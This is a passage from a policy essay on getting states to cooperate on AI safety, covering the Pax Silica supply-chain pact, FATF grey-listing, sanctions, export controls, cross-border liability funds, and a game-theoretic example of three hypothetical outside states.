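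Pax Silica is meant to secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and the other things AI depends on. In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full, the ten governments affirm a shared interest in protecting infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks, and technology whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. A government could honour the whole declaration and still let companies on its territory release untested models that help people make pathogens.

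Pax Silica's aims overlap somewhat with preventing catastrophe. The declaration also covers technology whose misuse could endanger the participants' national security, and better protection against theft would keep a dangerous closed model away from criminals as well as from China. One of five proposed working groups deals with AI security and resilience. Participants discussed what the groups might deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). If the security group produced a testing standard and the United States made access to chips depend on meeting it, Pax Silica would start to work as a safety club.

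Its leaders have shown little interest in that. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said in June that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said one aim of the AI race was to make American-led systems "the global default". When India joined in February, it and the United States committed themselves to "pro-innovation" regulation. The announcement, reproduced in News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026), presented this as an answer to restrictive regimes elsewhere. A government that wanted to please the club might therefore write looser safety rules, although nothing in the declaration requires it to.

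The benefits of membership are still modest. Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible outcomes by August, and he warned that it would be undercut if partners saw no clear benefits. The initiative did not include Canada or Mexico. Bean thought real-time tracking of shipments, part of a pilot project in Panama, might help enforce export controls on chips. Inspectors could one day use the same records to see where large numbers of chips had gone, which would help them verify restraint.

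A reward also has to be predictable. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its two newest models for all foreign nationals, The National reports. British and Japanese citizens lost access too, although both countries belonged to Pax Silica. Washington later eased the restrictions, but a government has no reason to change its conduct to keep access that it can lose whatever it does.

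Outsiders, and even friends, may respond to restricted access by building their own technology. In December, eight large European companies, including Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, pledged to develop European computing capacity and chip design. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies, so Europe must invest where its dependence was most risky. If that investment succeeds, the next threat to withhold access will have less effect in Europe, and there will be more frontier developers to bring into any agreement.

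### Lists, sanctions and export controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a body of 40 members, mostly large economies, that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Experts from other countries assess each state's laws and how well officials apply them. FATF gives a state that does badly time to improve, and may then put it on a public list, known informally as the grey list, with an agreed plan of reforms. It also keeps a shorter black list, which in recent years has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and calls on other countries to take special precautions with the states on it. Much of the pressure on listed countries comes from banks, because dealing with customers there means more checks and a higher risk of a fine.

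The lists do change laws. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) and earlier work, Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted ones, and she attributes much of this to pressure from banks and investors. South Africa went on the grey list in February 2023 and came off in October 2025, after completing the 22 actions it had promised.

It is less certain that better laws stop criminals. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. The firms were in more than 180 countries, and almost half of the replies did not ask for the proof of identity that FATF's standards require. Firms in small tax havens, which had faced years of pressure, obeyed the rules more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries, which had faced much less. This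 suggests that pressure can improve compliance and that rich countries have received too little of it.

Listing can be expensive for a country. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows to developing and emerging economies by an average of 7.6% of national income. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect on bank payments, with the number a listed country received from abroad falling by up to 10%. Both estimates are uncertain because countries are often listed at a time of other financial trouble. Still, even a fraction of the larger estimate would be a heavy penalty for a state that had only failed to train enough investigators.

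FATF has acknowledged this, and in October 2024 it changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and gave the least developed countries longer to improve. It has had less success with powerful members. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not listed the country, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. FATF decides by consensus, and several members have close ties with Moscow.

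No comparable body grades countries on AI safety. Such a body would need agreed standards, assessors, and private firms whose response to a bad grade would hurt a careless government. Cloud providers, chip suppliers and insurers could fill the role of the banks. The closest existing example may be the American rule on synthetic DNA, because a foreign supplier that fails certification will lose customers without any government sanctioning its country. A list would work best with a concrete standard, such as whether DNA firms refuse test orders, because a vague one such as "adequate oversight of frontier models" would let assessors favor friendly countries.

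Sanctions cost the states that impose them more than a list does. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged that sanctions contributed to at least partial success in about a third of some 200 cases, and in about half of those aimed at a modest policy change. Robert Pape had examined the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five, largely because he thought military force or other causes explained the rest. But studies of completed cases may underrate sanctions, because the most effective threats never have to be carried out.

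For an AI agreement, trade threats are better suited to modest demands. A threat to restrict trade has a fair chance of getting a free-riding state to screen DNA orders, but a much smaller chance of getting it to close a profitable industry or abandon a weapon.

Export controls deny a state what it needs, so they work without persuading it. One example is the American rule on chips in foreign data centres, which appeared on the day of the San Francisco signing (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Such controls can delay a dangerous capability, but AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests they have not kept Chinese developers far behind in cyber skills. They also leave the target with little reason to cooperate on safety if no safety measure would get them lifted. To use the controls to obtain restraint, the United States would have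 to name the conduct that would end them.

### Making states and developers pay for harm abroad

Liability would change a government's calculation without anyone having to offer or threaten anything at the time. In the earlier cybercrime example, the government lost 4 by policing a group that caused foreigners losses of 100. If it expected to pay compensation for more than 4% of those losses, it would do better to police the group.

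International law already contains much of the principle. In 1941 arbitrators in the *Trail Smelter* case held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a Canadian smelter had done to farms in Washington State. A state has a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other countries from its territory, though it is not automatically responsible for what private companies or criminals do. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the state's means. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change in an advisory opinion and said that a state in breach might have to pay compensation.

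In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states are already legally obliged to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. They concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, and the United States has long denied that it is binding law. The argument may have more effect in national courts, but only in countries whose governments obey court rulings. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster.

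Collecting compensation from a state is harder than declaring that it has a duty to pay. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under a treaty on damage from space objects, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. No government brought a claim over Chernobyl, which did far more harm. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and none of the United States, China and Russia has given general consent in advance. In March 2025 the US state of Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China over its conduct early in the COVID-19 pandemic. China did not take part in the case and rejects the judgment.

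Claims against developers may be a way round this. Under strict liability, a victim has to show only that the system caused the damage, not that the developer was careless. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares strict liability with other measures used for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and environmental damage, including funds that pool contributions and compensate victims wherever they live. Oil shipping has had such a fund since the 1970s. Shipowners pay first, up to a limit, and companies that receive oil by sea pay into the fund for the rest. The fund has dealt with about 150 spills.

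Such a fund could also give developers a reason to be careful if safer developers paid less. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year. If the fund charged the developer that amount, the developer would save money by spending less than $500 million a year on a safeguard that halved the risk. Ordinary liability would have a weaker effect, because a company worth $1 trillion could lose at most a tenth of the damage.

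But nobody knows the true probability, so the charge would be a guess informed by tests. Tran adds that victims may not know which country's law applies or which of several companies caused the harm, and that some countries' courts and insurance markets could not handle the claims. If public money covers those claims, taxpayers bear the risks of private companies. Tran doubts that rival states will soon agree on binding rules, and does not propose a particular institution. Even the EU withdrew its own proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. In the Paris call, governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. A good first step would be for the six signatories to let one another's citizens sue in their courts on equal terms.

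### Rules that other people wrote

States that stay outside often object to how members made the rules. FATF's 40 members set standards that some 200 jurisdictions have to follow. All six governments that signed the Paris call are from high-income countries. After the San Francisco signing, Tseng reports, China's foreign ministry called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed exclusive groupings. The State Department had said at Pax Silica's launch that it did not mean to isolate any country, according to VOA, but Helberg's talk of winning a race makes that assurance hard for Beijing to believe.

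The United States has a similar complaint. Kraus describes its resentment of European privacy and online-safety laws that have led or may lead to large fines on American companies. The American government has no vote in Brussels and has treated such laws as foreign restrictions on its industry.

Supporters of an agreement can answer that a country's carelessness may kill people elsewhere, so it is not entitled to decide alone how much risk to take. This is sound, but it applies most strongly to the states that have frontier developers. Those states cannot reasonably use the argument against a country with one DNA firm while rejecting outside inspection of their own laboratories. Smallpox vaccination and the ozone treaty suggest a second answer, that rules written by a few states can still benefit nearly everyone. Outsiders are more likely to accept this if rich states have to do more and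 poorer states get help to comply. The ozone treaty gave developing countries later deadlines and a fund to help them meet its requirements.

Letting every state help with the drafting would answer the objection directly, but it would take longer. WHO's members have missed their deadline on sharing pathogens, and an equally slow AI agreement would be out of date before anyone signed it. As a workable compromise, a small group could write a technical standard, apply it to itself first, publish the results, and then let any state that adopts the standard help revise it. The objection would then be much weaker, and a government's continued refusal would reveal more about its reasons.

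### Three outside states

Three invented states can join the 20-state game, in which each contribution takes 1 from the state that makes it and gives every state 0.3. A state now contributes by passing a law on DNA screening and on reporting large AI training runs, and by providing the staff to enforce it.

State A is indifferent because it thinks full protection is worth only 0.5 to it, or 0.025 for each of the 20 contributions, so it would lose 0.975 by passing the law. Members should first show it what an epidemic would do to its own people. If that convinces A that full protection is worth 6, it would still lose 0.7 by passing the law, so persuasion alone would turn it from an indifferent state into a free-rider. But if members also pay the law's direct cost of 1, A gains a little even if it still values full protection at 0.5. Four members could split that cost at 0.25 each and receive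 0.3 each from A's contribution. They should pay in stages and test whether the law works.

State B is a free-rider that loses 0.7 by contributing. Members could afford to pay it, but a dozen similar states might then expect the same. Members can instead make access to their chips and models conditional on the law, which is worth 0.5 to B after allowing for Chinese alternatives, and threaten B with a FATF-style listing, from which it would lose another 0.4. B would lose 0.9 in total, so it will contribute if it thinks members are more than about 78% likely to carry out both threats. The plan could fail if one large member keeps selling to B regardless. Members should therefore agree among themselves before they approach B, and check that it has enough staff to comply, since otherwise they would be punishing it for a lack of capacity.

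State C profits from the danger by renting computing power to developers who want to avoid other countries' limits. This business earns it 8, and it would lose 8.7 by passing and enforcing the law. The package for B would barely affect C. Suppose that closing the business is worth 30 to the other states, because the developers who use it are the most reckless. Those states could afford to pay C to close it, but other governments might then open data centres in the hope of being paid to close them.

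C is vulnerable because it imports its chips. Suppliers could refuse to sell to data centres that don't report their largest customers. If the business then shrinks as the old chips age until it is worth 2, C's loss from complying falls to 2.7, and an offer of 3, in investment and chips for ordinary customers, should be enough. The restriction has to come first, because C would have no reason to accept 3 while the business still earned 8. If C still refuses, it probably values the harm to a rival or has found another chip supplier, and the members would do better to spend the 3 on their own defences.
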